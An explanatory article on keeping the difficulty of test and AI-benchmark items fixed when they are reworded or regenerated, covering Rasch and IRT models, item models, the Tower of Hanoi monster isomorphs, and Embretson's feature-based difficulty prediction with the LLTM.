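# Keeping the difficulty of test items fixed when they are regenerated or rephrased

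## What difficulty is and what it means to keep it fixed

A test item is a single question or task in an exam or an AI benchmark, which is a set of tasks for comparing AI models. Test makers often have to replace or reword items, and they usually want the new ones to be as hard as the old, so that a score this year means what the same score meant last year. One way to attempt this is to describe what makes an item hard and write a replacement that fits the description. Psychometricians, who specialize in measuring abilities, have worked on rule-based item writing since the late 1960s, and AI benchmark builders have more recently run into much the same problem.

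### Why items have to change

In human testing, the main reason to regenerate items is exposure. Many large examinations run on computers throughout the year, and people who have taken the test can pass its questions to people who have not. The test maker therefore needs a large bank of items and has to keep refilling it. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate that a 40-item adaptive test, in which a computer picks each question based on earlier answers, needs a bank of at least 2,000 items if it is given twice a year. Items written by specialists cost $1,500 to $2,500 each, so a bank of 2,000 would cost $3 million to $5 million.

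For AI benchmarks, the corresponding problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items. Most benchmarks are on the public internet, and developers train language models on text from there. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training data, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, also count a lightly paraphrased copy of a training text as contamination, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. If they are right, a small rewording may leave the item recognisable, while a large one is more likely to change its difficulty.

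New items are meant to keep score comparisons valid, but they fail to do so if their difficulty changes. Suppose a model answers 73% of the old items correctly and 62% of the new ones. It may have memorised some of the old answers, or the new items may be harder. For this reason, Chen and colleagues include stable complexity among their criteria for judging benchmarks that regenerate their items.

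For human test takers, the same problem is one of fairness. Testing programmes that keep issuing new editions expect scores to keep the same meaning over time (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010, *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*). But Kolen (1988) notes that the alternate versions of a test, called forms, differ somewhat in difficulty even when developers match them as closely as they can, so people who get the easier form have an advantage. The usual remedy is equating, which adjusts scores statistically for the difficulty of the form without changing the items. Equating requires data that link the forms, such as answers from people who took both, or a block of items common to both.

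### Measured difficulty

The crudest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of test takers who get it right. That share depends on who took the test, just as a person's score depends on the items in it. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, Wright gives the example of a schoolboy whose mark of 100 percent might mean that he was clever, or only that the test was easy.

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate the two by giving the test taker one number and the item another. The simplest member is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes it as a model with one parameter for each item's difficulty and one for each individual's ability:

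P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a particular test taker answers a particular item correctly, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and b is the item's measured difficulty. P depends only on θ − b. When θ equals b, P is 50%, so b is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which in this model equals θ − b.

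If a test taker has θ = 1 and an item has b = 0, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the item is replaced with one at b = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and P falls to 1/1.61, or 62%. The size of the drop depends on the test taker's ability. The same half-logit increase in difficulty lowers P from 50% to 38% at θ = 0, but only from 98% to 97% at θ = 4. A very strong group can therefore score almost the same on items that have become noticeably harder.

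The raw success rate therefore depends on the group taking the item. On an item with b = 0, 73% will succeed if everyone in the group has θ = 1, but only 27% will if everyone has θ = −1. The success rate can also stay the same when the item gets harder. If b rises from 0 to 0.5 and the group's θ rises from 1 to 1.5, 73% will still succeed.

The comparison between two items is steadier. A person's odds of success on an item are exp(θ − b), so their odds at b = 0 are about 1.65 times their odds at b = 0.5, whatever their θ. If the model fits, data from a strong group and a weak group should therefore show the same difference in difficulty, apart from sampling error. Wright and Linacre (1987), in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity*, derive the whole formula from a requirement of this kind. They also quote Rasch's restriction that such comparisons hold only within a specified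 frame of reference, roughly a given class of people facing a given class of items.

Schoolchildren and language models appear to be different frames of reference. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, use the same formula with a language model as the test taker and a benchmark question as the item. The resulting b describes difficulty for those models. Even within such a group, one number per item may not be enough. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that two models with similar overall performance can be good at different sets of questions. This reference treats measured difficulty as relative to a group, though some researchers dispute that difficulty has to be relative.

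The formula also shows why a drop in score is ambiguous when a leaked benchmark is regenerated. A model's accuracy falls from 73% to 62% if b rises by 0.5, or if the model's effective θ drops by 0.5 because memory no longer helps. We can't tell which happened from the model's scores on the two sets alone, so we have to establish the difficulty of the new items separately, for instance with test takers who never saw the old ones.

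Establishing an item's difficulty requires calibration, which means giving the item to test takers and estimating b from their answers. A precise estimate takes many answers. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of b, its typical estimation error, is at best about 2/√N logits for N test takers. With 100 test takers, that is 0.2 for one item and about 0.28 for the difference between two, so an apparent shift of half a logit could still be chance. With twenty AI models, it is 0.45 for a single item. Standard errors can be much smaller with school data. In *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), the items had a median of 2,155 student answers each and an average standard error of 0.061.

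Two richer IRT models add to the description of an item. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the three-parameter version, which amounts to

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers, and c is a floor that allows for guessing. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model, and setting a to 1 as well gives the Rasch model back. A replacement item can keep its b and still behave differently. With b = 0 and no guessing, raising a from 1 to 2 lifts a test taker at θ = 1 from 73% to 88% and lowers one at θ = −1 from 27% to 12%.

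### Describing what makes an item hard

Calibrating every new item is slow and expensive, and it exposes the item to people before the test. A test maker who knew in advance which features make an item hard could skip much of this calibration. A difficulty description is a structured record of those features, used as a specification for new items. It can be a list, a template, a set of ratings, a sentence or, at its most exact, an equation that adds up a weight for each feature.

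*Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) illustrates the vocabulary with a sixth-grade word problem. Ann has paid $1,525 for a square lawn at $45 per square metre. How long is one side? The pupil divides 1,525 by 45 to get an area of 33.9 square metres, then takes the square root to get a side of 5.8 metres.

Suppose Ann has instead paid $1,600 at $30 per square metre. The area is now 53.3 square metres and the side 7.3 metres, but the pupil follows the same two steps in the same order. The payment and the price are incidentals, which are features meant to be changed without altering difficulty. Items that differ only in incidentals are called isomorphs, and the test maker intends them to be equally hard.

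In another version, the lawn costs $1,525, again at $45 per square metre, but it is circular and the question asks for its radius. The pupil has to know the formula for the area of a circle and divide by π before taking the square root, which gives 3.3 metres. The lawn's shape is a "radical", a feature that alters difficulty when it is changed. Gierl and colleagues use the term "variants" for items that differ in a radical.

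The template behind such a set is called an item model. For the square lawn, it consists of the wording with slots for the payment and the price, the permitted values for each slot, and a rule for computing the answer. Three payments and two prices give six items, which form an item family. Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, expect isomorphs to have comparable content and to be psychometrically exchangeable. If they are, the test maker can calibrate the item model once and apply the resulting b to every item in the family.

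The word "intends" is important, though. Gierl and colleagues define incidentals as surface features that do not alter difficulty, while Peh and colleagues write, more cautiously, of features that should not alter it. The cautious wording seems preferable because calling a feature incidental is a prediction about how test takers will respond, and that prediction can be wrong.

How far the prediction can be trusted depends partly on how it was made. With what Gierl and colleagues call strong theory, a model of how people solve the task identifies the features that affect difficulty in enough detail to predict and control it. They found few such theories, all for specific tasks such as mental rotation, in which people imagine a figure being turned. With weak theory, the test maker starts from a parent item, often one already used, and relies on experience and guidelines to decide what can safely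 vary.

### Four meanings of "the same item again"

Someone who says that a new item is the same as an old one may mean that it has the same correct answer, takes the same steps to solve, or has the same measured difficulty. Someone who says this about a whole test may mean only that the average score is the same. These are separate claims, and small examples can show that one may be true when another is false.

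"What is 6 × 7?" and "What is the sum of the even numbers from 2 to 12?" both have the answer 42, but most children would presumably find the sum harder, because it takes a string of additions rather than one remembered fact. Keeping the answer the same therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps or the difficulty stay the same. It is still useful to check the answer, because a rewording that accidentally changes it leads to incorrect marks, and a program can often do this easily.

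Keeping the solution steps the same does not guarantee the same difficulty either. Suppose Ann pays $1,600 at $16 per square metre. The pupil still divides and takes a square root, but the area is now 100 and the side is 10. Without a calculator, the square root of 100 is far easier to find than the square root of 33.9. Changing numbers that a template would list as incidental has changed the answer and, very probably, b.

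An item's difficulty can also change when its answer and steps both stay the same. A new version of the original lawn problem could use long sentences and give the price per square metre in a remark about a neighbour's garden. The side would still be 5.8 metres and the arithmetic would be the same, but some pupils would overlook the price.

Two items can be equally difficult without having the same answer or requiring the same method. For example, a question on fractions and a question on reading a graph may both have a difficulty of b = 0.5 for this year's pupils. If next year's pupils spend more time on graphs, the two questions may no longer be equally difficult.

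Averages over a whole test are the easiest figures to obtain and the easiest to misread. Take an old test of two items, both at b = 0, and a new one in which one item has become easier (b = −1) and the other harder (b = 1). The Rasch formula gives these expected scores:

| Ability θ | Old test, average | New test, easier item | New test, harder item | New test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 12% | 31% |
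| 0 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% | 69% |

A group at θ = 0 averages 50% on both tests, so its average doesn't show that each item's difficulty has shifted by a full logit. The average does change for other groups, with weaker test takers gaining about four points and stronger ones losing about four.

This example fails the standard in the Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) that it should not matter to a test taker which of two tests they take. *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms* (Levine, 1955) gives an older and less demanding definition, which requires the two tests to have equal averages and equal standard deviations in a single group. The example would probably fail that definition too in a group of mixed ability, since the new test brings strong and weak scores closer together.

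Comparing total scores would not reveal every change in item difficulty. Suppose the old test had one item at b = −1 and another at b = 1, and the new test swaps their difficulties. Each item has shifted by two logits, but under the Rasch model the total scores have the same distribution as before at every level of ability. The swap therefore doesn't affect the totals on a fixed test. It would bias the ability estimates in an adaptive test, where each person sees only some of the items and the computer relies on each item's old b.

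## The same puzzle told as different stories: the Tower of Hanoi experiments

Changing the lawn in the word problem to a circle changes the calculation, which explains why the difficulty can change. Psychologists have also studied a more puzzling case, in which only the story changes and every legal step stays the same. Herbert Simon and John Hayes began this work in the 1970s with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes from peg to peg. They called their versions "problem isomorphs", meaning only that the versions had matching positions and moves. In item writing, the term "isomorphs" refers to items that are meant to be equally hard.

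### Discs, globes and monsters

The puzzle in these experiments has three discs and three pegs. The player moves one disc at a time, takes only the top disc from a peg, and never puts a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the rules fix the order of discs on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements, or states. A purely formal description consists of these states, the legal moves between them, a starting state and a goal.

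Simon and Hayes kept all of this and replaced the objects. A small, a medium and a large monster have three globes between them, and each monster has to end up with a globe of its own size. In the Monster Move version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its own globe but can change the globe's size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of both versions, which match those of the Tower as follows:

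| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disc | A globe | A monster |
| A peg | A monster | A globe size |
| The smallest disc | The largest globe | The largest monster |
| Only one disc may move at a time. | Only one globe may move at a time. | Only one globe may change at a time. |
| Only the top disc on a peg may move. | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger may move. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change. |
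| A disc may not go on top of a smaller one. | A globe may not go to a monster holding a larger one. | A globe may not change to the size of a larger monster's globe. |

Suppose the large disc is on the left peg, the small disc on the middle peg and the medium disc on the right peg, and the player wants to swap the small and medium discs. The medium disc cannot go to the middle peg while the small disc is there, so the player first moves the small disc to the left peg, then the medium disc to the middle peg, and then the small disc to the right peg.

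In Monster Move, the left, middle and right pegs become the small, medium and large monsters. The medium monster has the large globe and the large monster has the medium one. The large monster cannot pass the medium globe to the medium monster, who is holding a larger one. So the medium monster first passes the large globe to the small monster, then the large monster passes the medium globe to the medium monster, and finally the small monster passes the large globe to the large monster.

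In Monster Change, the pegs become the three globe sizes. The large monster holds a medium globe and the medium monster holds a large one. The medium monster cannot shrink its globe to medium, because a larger monster has one of that size. So the large monster first shrinks its globe to small, the medium monster then shrinks its own to medium, and the large monster expands its globe to large.

The solution takes three moves in each version, and any other legal sequence of moves in one version has a counterpart in the other two. If difficulty depended only on the number of states, the choices at each step or the length of the shortest solution, the three versions would be equally hard.

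### How long people took

Kotovsky and Kushmerick report that in the early experiments people took about twice as long on average to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, then tried a wider range of versions. The hardest took 29.39 minutes on average, 16 times as long as the 1.83 minutes for the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs.

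The source of those times is unclear. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) attribute a gap of the same size, under two minutes versus half an hour, to a 1977 chapter by Hayes and Simon. They also report that a control group in the 1985 work solved Monster Change in only 14 minutes, which is less than eight times 1.83. In their own experiment, six students working with pencil and paper averaged 42 minutes on Monster Change. The order of difficulty looks reliable, but the figure of 16 is the largest ratio in one set of comparisons and probably depends a good deal on who took part and how. Because it is a ratio of solution times, it also can't be converted directly into a difference in b, which is estimated from right and wrong answers.

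Some changes of story made no difference. In another puzzle, the player ferries missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. Several researchers in the 1970s substituted other pairs of creatures, such as elves and men, and found no measurable change in solution times or in the pattern of moves. The characters' names were incidentals in that puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, turning an object that changes hands into an object that changes size was a radical, even though both versions have the same formal description.

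### Rules, memory and planning

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the differences mainly to the work of learning the rules, applying them and keeping track of everything in memory. They thought real-world knowledge also played a part, since people already know how discs behave on a peg.

In one experiment, they isolated the checking of a single move by showing people a move for a moment and timing how long people took to judge whether it was legal. In Monster Move, people were fairly quick to compare two globes held by the same monster and slower when different monsters held them, presumably because they had to remember one globe while considering the other. Monster Change was harder still, because people had to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. Ranking moves and versions by the number of objects and places a person had to keep in mind predicted which moves were slow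 to judge and which versions were hard.

But the extra time per move was far too small to explain the gap in total time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick trace the gap to a long exploratory phase at the start, which lasted longer in the harder versions. During this phase people moved slowly and made frequent errors, and they ended it as far from the goal as when they started. They then moved quickly to the solution in the last minute or so, at about the same speed in every version.

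The timing of the last moves suggests that people had begun to plan moves in pairs, first clearing an obstacle and then making the move they wanted. When the shortest solution had five moves, they typically paused, made two moves, paused again and made the remaining three. To plan a pair, a person has to keep both moves in mind and check each against the rules, and someone still struggling to remember the rules lacks the mental capacity to do that. Slightly increasing the mental load of each move can therefore delay the solution by many minutes, because people take longer to become able to plan.

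Counting only legal moves would have missed most of this. In the data that Kotovsky and Kushmerick used, people made about 13 and 18 legal moves on two Monster Change puzzles with different starting positions, and about 16 and 15 on the corresponding Monster Move puzzles. The number of illegal moves differed more, with 10 and 14 on the Monster Change puzzles and 9 and 8 on the Monster Move puzzles.

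### Birds and worms

For young children, rewording a single question can have a very large effect. Hudson (1983), in *Correspondences and Numerical Differences between Disjoint Sets*, showed children pictures with more birds than worms. One question was "How many more birds than worms are there?" For the other, the children imagined the birds racing to get a worm each, and had to say how many birds wouldn't get one. The percentages of correct answers usually quoted from the study are these:

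| Age group | How many more birds than worms? | How many birds won't get a worm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery school | 17% | 83% |
| Kindergarten | 25% | 96% |
| First grade | 64% | 100% |

If all the nursery children had the same ability, the two questions would differ in difficulty by about 3.2 logits under the Rasch formula. That is more than six times the half-logit shift in the earlier example, even though both questions are about the same picture and have the same answer.

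With five birds and three worms, both answers are 5 − 3 = 2, so a description of only the numbers and the operation would be the same for both questions. Hudson concluded that the children could match one set against the other but misunderstood the phrase "how many more than". The story about the race also suggests a method, giving each bird a worm and counting the birds left over, so the rewording may have changed the steps the children took as well as the language they had to understand. In that respect, the comparison is less well controlled than the one between the monster puzzles, where the legal moves correspond exactly.

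Other researchers found a similar gap when they removed the story altogether. In a 1988 experiment by Cummins and colleagues, described in Koedinger and Nathan (2004), first graders read that Mary had 6 marbles and John had 2, and had to say how many marbles John had "less than Mary". Only 27% were right, though all the children solved the matching problem in plain numbers.

### Adding memory load to the description

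A defender of difficulty descriptions could reply that the formal description was too short. If memory load and the complexity of the rules make a puzzle hard, the test maker can record them too. This reply has some merit. *Factors affecting the difficulty of comparison type word problems in primary mathematics (2025)* tested 651 Hungarian pupils in grades 3 and 4 on problems that differed in features a test maker could write down. One feature that strongly influenced difficulty was whether the wording matched the operation. For example, "Mary has 6 marbles, which is 2 more than John has" is a mismatch if the question is how many John has, because "more" suggests adding and the pupil has to subtract.

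Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned the memory account into a computer simulation of a person solving the monster puzzles. The memory load at any moment is the number of objects to imagine, plus the number of places to imagine, the number of current subgoals, and the number of chunks of memory that the relevant rule occupies. The two main rules of Monster Move start at 3 and 4 chunks, and those of Monster Change at 4 and 5. Memory holds about five chunks, and above that load the simulated solver becomes very likely to forget things, including the need to check a rule. Each time the solver breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning that rule well enough to hold it as a single chunk.

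Much like the human solvers, the simulation wandered for a long time and then finished quickly. Its choices of moves correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. But the researchers had derived the memory loads largely from earlier experiments on these same puzzles. They also set the chance of learning from an error at 0.6 for Monster Move and 0.3 for Monster Change, so they built in part of the difference between the versions by hand. They had not yet tried the simulation on a wider range of versions. The simulation is good evidence that memory load can explain a known difference in difficulty, but a test maker needs to predict the difficulty of a story that nobody has tried, which is much harder.

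Rule complexity is also hard to reduce to a number. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, gave 24 students puzzles about a waitress rearranging oranges on plates, with one to four rules to memorise. After adjusting for the length of the shortest solution, they found that the three-rule puzzle took longer than the puzzles with one or two rules, but adding a fourth rule made it no harder. Another 24 students had puzzles in which the objects enforced all but one of the rules. With full cups of coffee, for example, putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, and students could not move a cup that had another on top. These students made no errors, and their four-rule puzzle took longer than the three-rule one. So besides the number of rules, the description would have to record which rules the solver must remember and which are obvious from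 the objects.

Lewis and Spoor dispute that memory is the main problem. In the 1985 work, one group solved Monster Change using a physical model with balloons as the globes. They took 19 minutes, against 14 for the control group, although they could always see the current state. Lewis and Spoor argue that Monster Change is hard because people cannot easily picture what a move will do, since everyday objects don't change size on demand. When they put the puzzle on a computer screen, where students could click on a globe and see the result, one group of ten averaged 23 minutes, compared with 42 for the six who used pencil and paper.

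The groups were small, and the result doesn't rule out the memory account, since a screen that displays the new size also spares people the effort of imagining it. The same screen made students slower on the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, where they made over 40 moves, compared with 10.5 on paper. Because the change of display made one version easier and another harder, a test maker could not correct for it by adjusting every item's difficulty by the same amount.

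Practice also affects how hard each version is. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people 12 problems in each of three versions, all with a standardised computer interface. Monster Move was still the hardest and the ordinary Tower the easiest, with a version about stripping paint in between. But people became faster at the later versions, even though only 2 of the 37 participants could accurately describe what the versions had in common. The burden of the rules therefore depends partly on practice, and an estimate based on beginners will be too high for people who have practised. All these solvers were human, so separate experiments are needed to find out how language models respond to rewording.

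## Abstract reasoning items built from a model of how people solve them

The simulation of the monster puzzles used memory load to explain differences in difficulty that experiments had already found, whereas the psychologist Susan Embretson used it to design new test items and then checked whether their difficulty matched the design. She published her method, the cognitive design system, in 1998, and a year later worked out how a computer could write such items during the test. She applied the method mainly to matrix problems, which many intelligence tests include. The test taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing and must work out which figure belongs in the gap.

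### From a theory of solving to a set of items

Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, give an example in the notation that Embretson uses to specify an item. Each cell contains a shape filled with a pattern of lines, and the lines vary in direction and in weight. With numbers for the directions and weights, the item looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
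|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Triangle, direction 4, weight 1 | Diamond, direction 2, weight 1 | Circle, direction 1, weight 1 |
| Row 2 | Circle, direction 4, weight 2 | Triangle, direction 2, weight 2 | Diamond, direction 1, weight 2 |
| Row 3 | Diamond, direction 4, weight 3 | Circle, direction 2, weight 3 | ? |

Each shape appears once in every row and column, so the missing shape is a triangle. The direction of the lines depends on the column and their weight depends on the row, so the missing lines must have direction 1 and weight 3.

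Embretson based her model of how people solve matrix problems on the work of Carpenter, Just and Shell, who studied these problems in 1990 with eye tracking, experiments and a computer simulation. They distinguished five kinds of rule, from simplest to most complex: identity (something stays the same), pairwise progression (something changes step by step), figure addition or subtraction (two cells combine to give the third), distribution of three (three values appear once each in every row) and distribution of two (two values appear and the third cell has none). The example has two pairwise progressions, for direction and weight, and one distribution of three, for shape.

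Carpenter and her colleagues proposed that people try simple rules first and move to a more complex one only when those fail. A complex rule is therefore demanding even for someone who knows it, because they have to try the simpler rules first and remember that those failed. Embretson summarized this demand as a single number, also called memory load, which is the sum of the levels of all the rules in an item. If the levels run from 1 to 5 in the order above, the example has a load of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The order is not perfect, since Embretson found that figure addition could be very easy or very hard.

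The 1990 theory covered only the reasoning. Embretson added the process of taking in the figures, which she expected to depend on how they were displayed. Her display features included overlay, where figures lie on top of one another; fusion, where overlaid figures lose their separate borders; and distortion, where a figure's shape is warped from one cell to another.

Embretson first tested these features on an existing test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. But features tend to occur together in existing tests, as Embretson explains in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*. If the items with many rules also have a particular kind of display, a test maker can't tell which feature makes them difficult. A test maker who generates the items can combine features freely and so separate their effects.

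Embretson specified 30 structures for her Abstract Reasoning Test, each with its own combination of features, and produced five items from each, 150 in total. Items with the same structure had the same rules but different figures. So the rules were the intended radicals, the choice of figures was an incidental, and the five items from each structure were isomorphs.

### Turning features into a predicted difficulty

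To get from a list of features to a value of b, Embretson drew on a model that Gerhard Fischer had published in 1973, the linear logistic test model (LLTM). It keeps the Rasch formula for the chance of a correct answer but replaces each item's separate difficulty with a sum:

b_i = Σ q_ik η_k + c

Here q_ik is the amount of feature k in item i, η_k (eta) is the number of logits that each unit of the feature adds, and c is a constant. The q values form a table with a row for each item and a column for each feature. According to Baghaei and Kubinger's *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (2015), experts fill in this table in advance, based on their theory of how people solve the items. A computer then finds the weights η that make the test takers' answers most probable.

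The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the constant is −1.5, each rule adds 0.6 and overlaid figures add 0.3. Four items would then have these predicted difficulties:

| Item | Rules | Overlay | Calculation | Predicted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, separate figures | 1 | 0 | −1.5 + 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Three rules, separate figures | 3 | 0 | −1.5 + 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Three rules, overlaid triangles and circles | 3 | 1 | −1.5 + 1.8 + 0.3 | 0.6 |
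| Three rules, overlaid squares and stars | 3 | 1 | −1.5 + 1.8 + 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last two items differ only in their shapes. The table has no column for shape, so their rows are identical and the model predicts the same difficulty for both. A test taker with θ = 0.6 should have a 50% chance of solving either. If people find stars harder to keep track of, and the last item's measured difficulty is 1.1, that test taker's chance of solving it is only 38%. Predicting this difference would require adding a column for shape.

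With five features, this description of difficulty needs only five weights and a constant, however many items there are, and a new item needs only its row in the table. A researcher can test the description by estimating each item's difficulty separately with the Rasch model and comparing the results with the sums. Fischer did this for a 29-item calculus test, using eight operations such as differentiating a polynomial or applying the quotient rule. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties was 0.87.

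In other attempts, a reasonable list of features left out something that affected difficulty. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a university statistics exam on which the operations students were supposed to perform, such as checking whether data were paired, did not account for the items' difficulties. The model fitted only after Kubinger added each item's position in the booklet and the length of its text, which most test makers would probably have classed as incidentals. For a German reading test, eight features, such as the complexity and coherence of the text, were also insufficient until the researcher added the number of answer options and the number of correct ones. The researchers made both additions after seeing the results, however, and Baghaei and Kubinger warn that a model improved in this way needs to be checked on a new sample.

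### How much the features explained

Yang and Embretson compared the features with the measured difficulties of all 150 abstract reasoning items. They describe the test takers as a large sample of young adults. A second analysis in the chapter uses answers from 818 young adults in Embretson's 1998 study. Two features that follow from an item's structure, memory load and the number of separate elements, explained 57.5% of the variance in difficulty. Adding integration (how closely the display combines its objects), distortion and fusion raised this to 61.2%.

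Memory load had the largest effect, at about 0.2 logits per unit. If a second distribution of three replaced one of the progressions in the example above, the item's memory load would rise from 8 to 10 and its predicted difficulty by 0.4 logits. This is useful to someone designing an item. The 61% is a good result for a theory of this kind, but it is easy to overrate as a check on whether new items are as hard as intended.

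Predicted and measured difficulty still typically differed by about 0.9 logits. Going by the published figures, the difficulties had a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits, which is the typical error from guessing the average difficulty for every item. The features therefore reduced the typical error by only a little over a third. In general, the remaining error is √(1 − R²) times the original spread, where R² is the share of variance explained, so even Fischer's correlation of 0.87 leaves about half the spread.

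An error of 0.9 logits is large for a single item. If a test taker has a 50% chance of answering an item of the predicted difficulty correctly, that chance rises to 71% if the item is actually 0.9 logits easier and falls to 29% if it is 0.9 logits harder. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the predictions for about a third of items are off by more than 0.9 logits. Sampling error is about 0.2 logits with 100 answers, so it can explain only a small part of the prediction error.

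A later analysis by Embretson helps to locate the problem. She used 90 of the items, three from each structure, to compare models that described the items in increasing detail. All the models below allow for discrimination (a) as well as difficulty. Misfit is minus twice the log-likelihood, so it is lower when a model makes the observed answers more probable. The last column, calculated from her figures, shows each model's share of the total improvement from the first row to the last.

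| What the model distinguishes | Parameters | Misfit | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all items are alike | 2 | 31,382 | 0% |
| Items by their features | 12 | 28,523 | 48% |
| Items by their structure | 60 | 26,152 | 88% |
| Every item separately | 180 | 25,406 | 100% |

An item's structure predicted its difficulty much better than its scores on the features did. Items from the same structure were therefore fairly close in difficulty, although the last model still fitted significantly better, so changing the figures did make some difference. Most of the variation in difficulty that the features missed was between structures. Reusing a structure with new figures therefore kept difficulty fixed better than the equation would suggest. The equation was much less reliable for predicting the difficulty of an untried structure.

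The weights for the display features are also less certain than those for the rules. Distortion raised difficulty by about 0.5 logits in the analysis of 150 items but lowered it by about 0.4 in the analysis of 90. In an experiment by Diehl and Embretson that crossed eight structures with eight kinds of display, the display had a significant but minor effect compared with the rules. A test maker would probably do better to keep the display constant than to correct for it with a weight. Embretson similarly notes that leaving out fusion and distortion would make perception matter very little.

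Overlay had no significant effect on difficulty in the 90-item analysis, but it lowered discrimination, or how well an item separates strong test takers from weak ones, by about 0.5. By Embretson's equations, a plain three-rule item has a difficulty (b) close to 0 and a discrimination of 1.28. Adding overlay lowers the discrimination to 0.77. The chance of success then falls from 78% to 68% for a test taker at θ = 1 and rises from 22% to 32% for one at θ = −1.

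### Allowing for leftover variation

Fischer's formula does not allow for these misses. It sets b equal to the weighted sum, so two items with the same row in the table must have exactly the same difficulty, and any remaining difference counts against the model. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls the basic model rather unrealistic because features almost never explain difficulty perfectly. With enough test takers, a statistical test can reject the LLTM even when its predictions are good. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a study of fraction problems with 2,612 Taiwanese pupils in which predicted and measured difficulties correlated at 0.95, yet the LLTM failed the usual comparison with the Rasch model. The researchers attributed this to the sensitivity of the statistical test in such a large sample.

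Later versions add an error term, as in an ordinary regression:

b_i = Σ q_ik η_k + c + ε_i

The error ε_i (epsilon) is the part of an item's difficulty that its features do not explain. It varies from item to item around an average of zero, with a standard deviation σ (sigma) that the researcher estimates from the data. De Boeck points out that each combination of features then defines a population of items, and a newly written item is a random draw from it. In the invented example, items with three rules and overlay would have an average difficulty of b = 0.6. About two-thirds of them would lie between 0.4 and 0.8 if σ = 0.2, and between −0.3 and 1.5 if σ = 0.9.

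For keeping difficulty fixed, σ is more informative than R², because R² also depends on how varied the items are. If σ is 0.9 and the features produce a spread of 1.1 logits between easy and hard designs, the features explain about 60% of the variance. If the test maker uses only designs of middling difficulty, with a spread of 0.5, the same features and weights explain only 24%, although each prediction is as accurate as before. A researcher can also raise R² by including some very easy and very hard items, without getting any better at matching the difficulty of a particular item.

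### What prediction error costs in a test

One objection to relying on predicted difficulties is that a good overall correlation can hide large errors in single items. Embretson replies that tests are meant to measure people, and that a person's score depends on many items. She cites several studies in which measurement error rose only modestly when predicted difficulties replaced calibrated ones, and suggests that adding a few items can make up for the increase.

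The reply is sound if the errors are independent, because items that are harder than predicted will then tend to offset items that are easier. With σ = 0.9 and 30 items, the error in the average difficulty is about 0.9/√30, or 0.16 logits. An ability estimate from 30 items has a standard error of roughly 0.37 even when every difficulty is known. Together they give a standard error of √(0.37² + 0.16²), or about 0.40, an increase of less than 10%.

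Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, tested the idea by simulation. They created a bank of 300 items in 30 families of ten. Three features determined each family's intended difficulty, and each item had its own random error. They then ran adaptive tests on 1,000 simulated test takers, using difficulties either calibrated item by item or predicted from the features by the LLTM. They varied how much of the variance the features explained and repeated each condition 50 times.

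The table gives the typical error in estimated ability after 30 items. The last column comes from the curve Luo and Yang fitted to show how many more items a test needs to reduce this error to 0.4 when it uses predicted difficulties.

| Variance explained | σ, in logits | Ability error, calibrated | Ability error, predicted | Extra items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.22 | 0.354 | 0.446 | 19 |
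| 70% | 0.98 | 0.355 | 0.418 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.353 | 0.392 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.367 | 2 |

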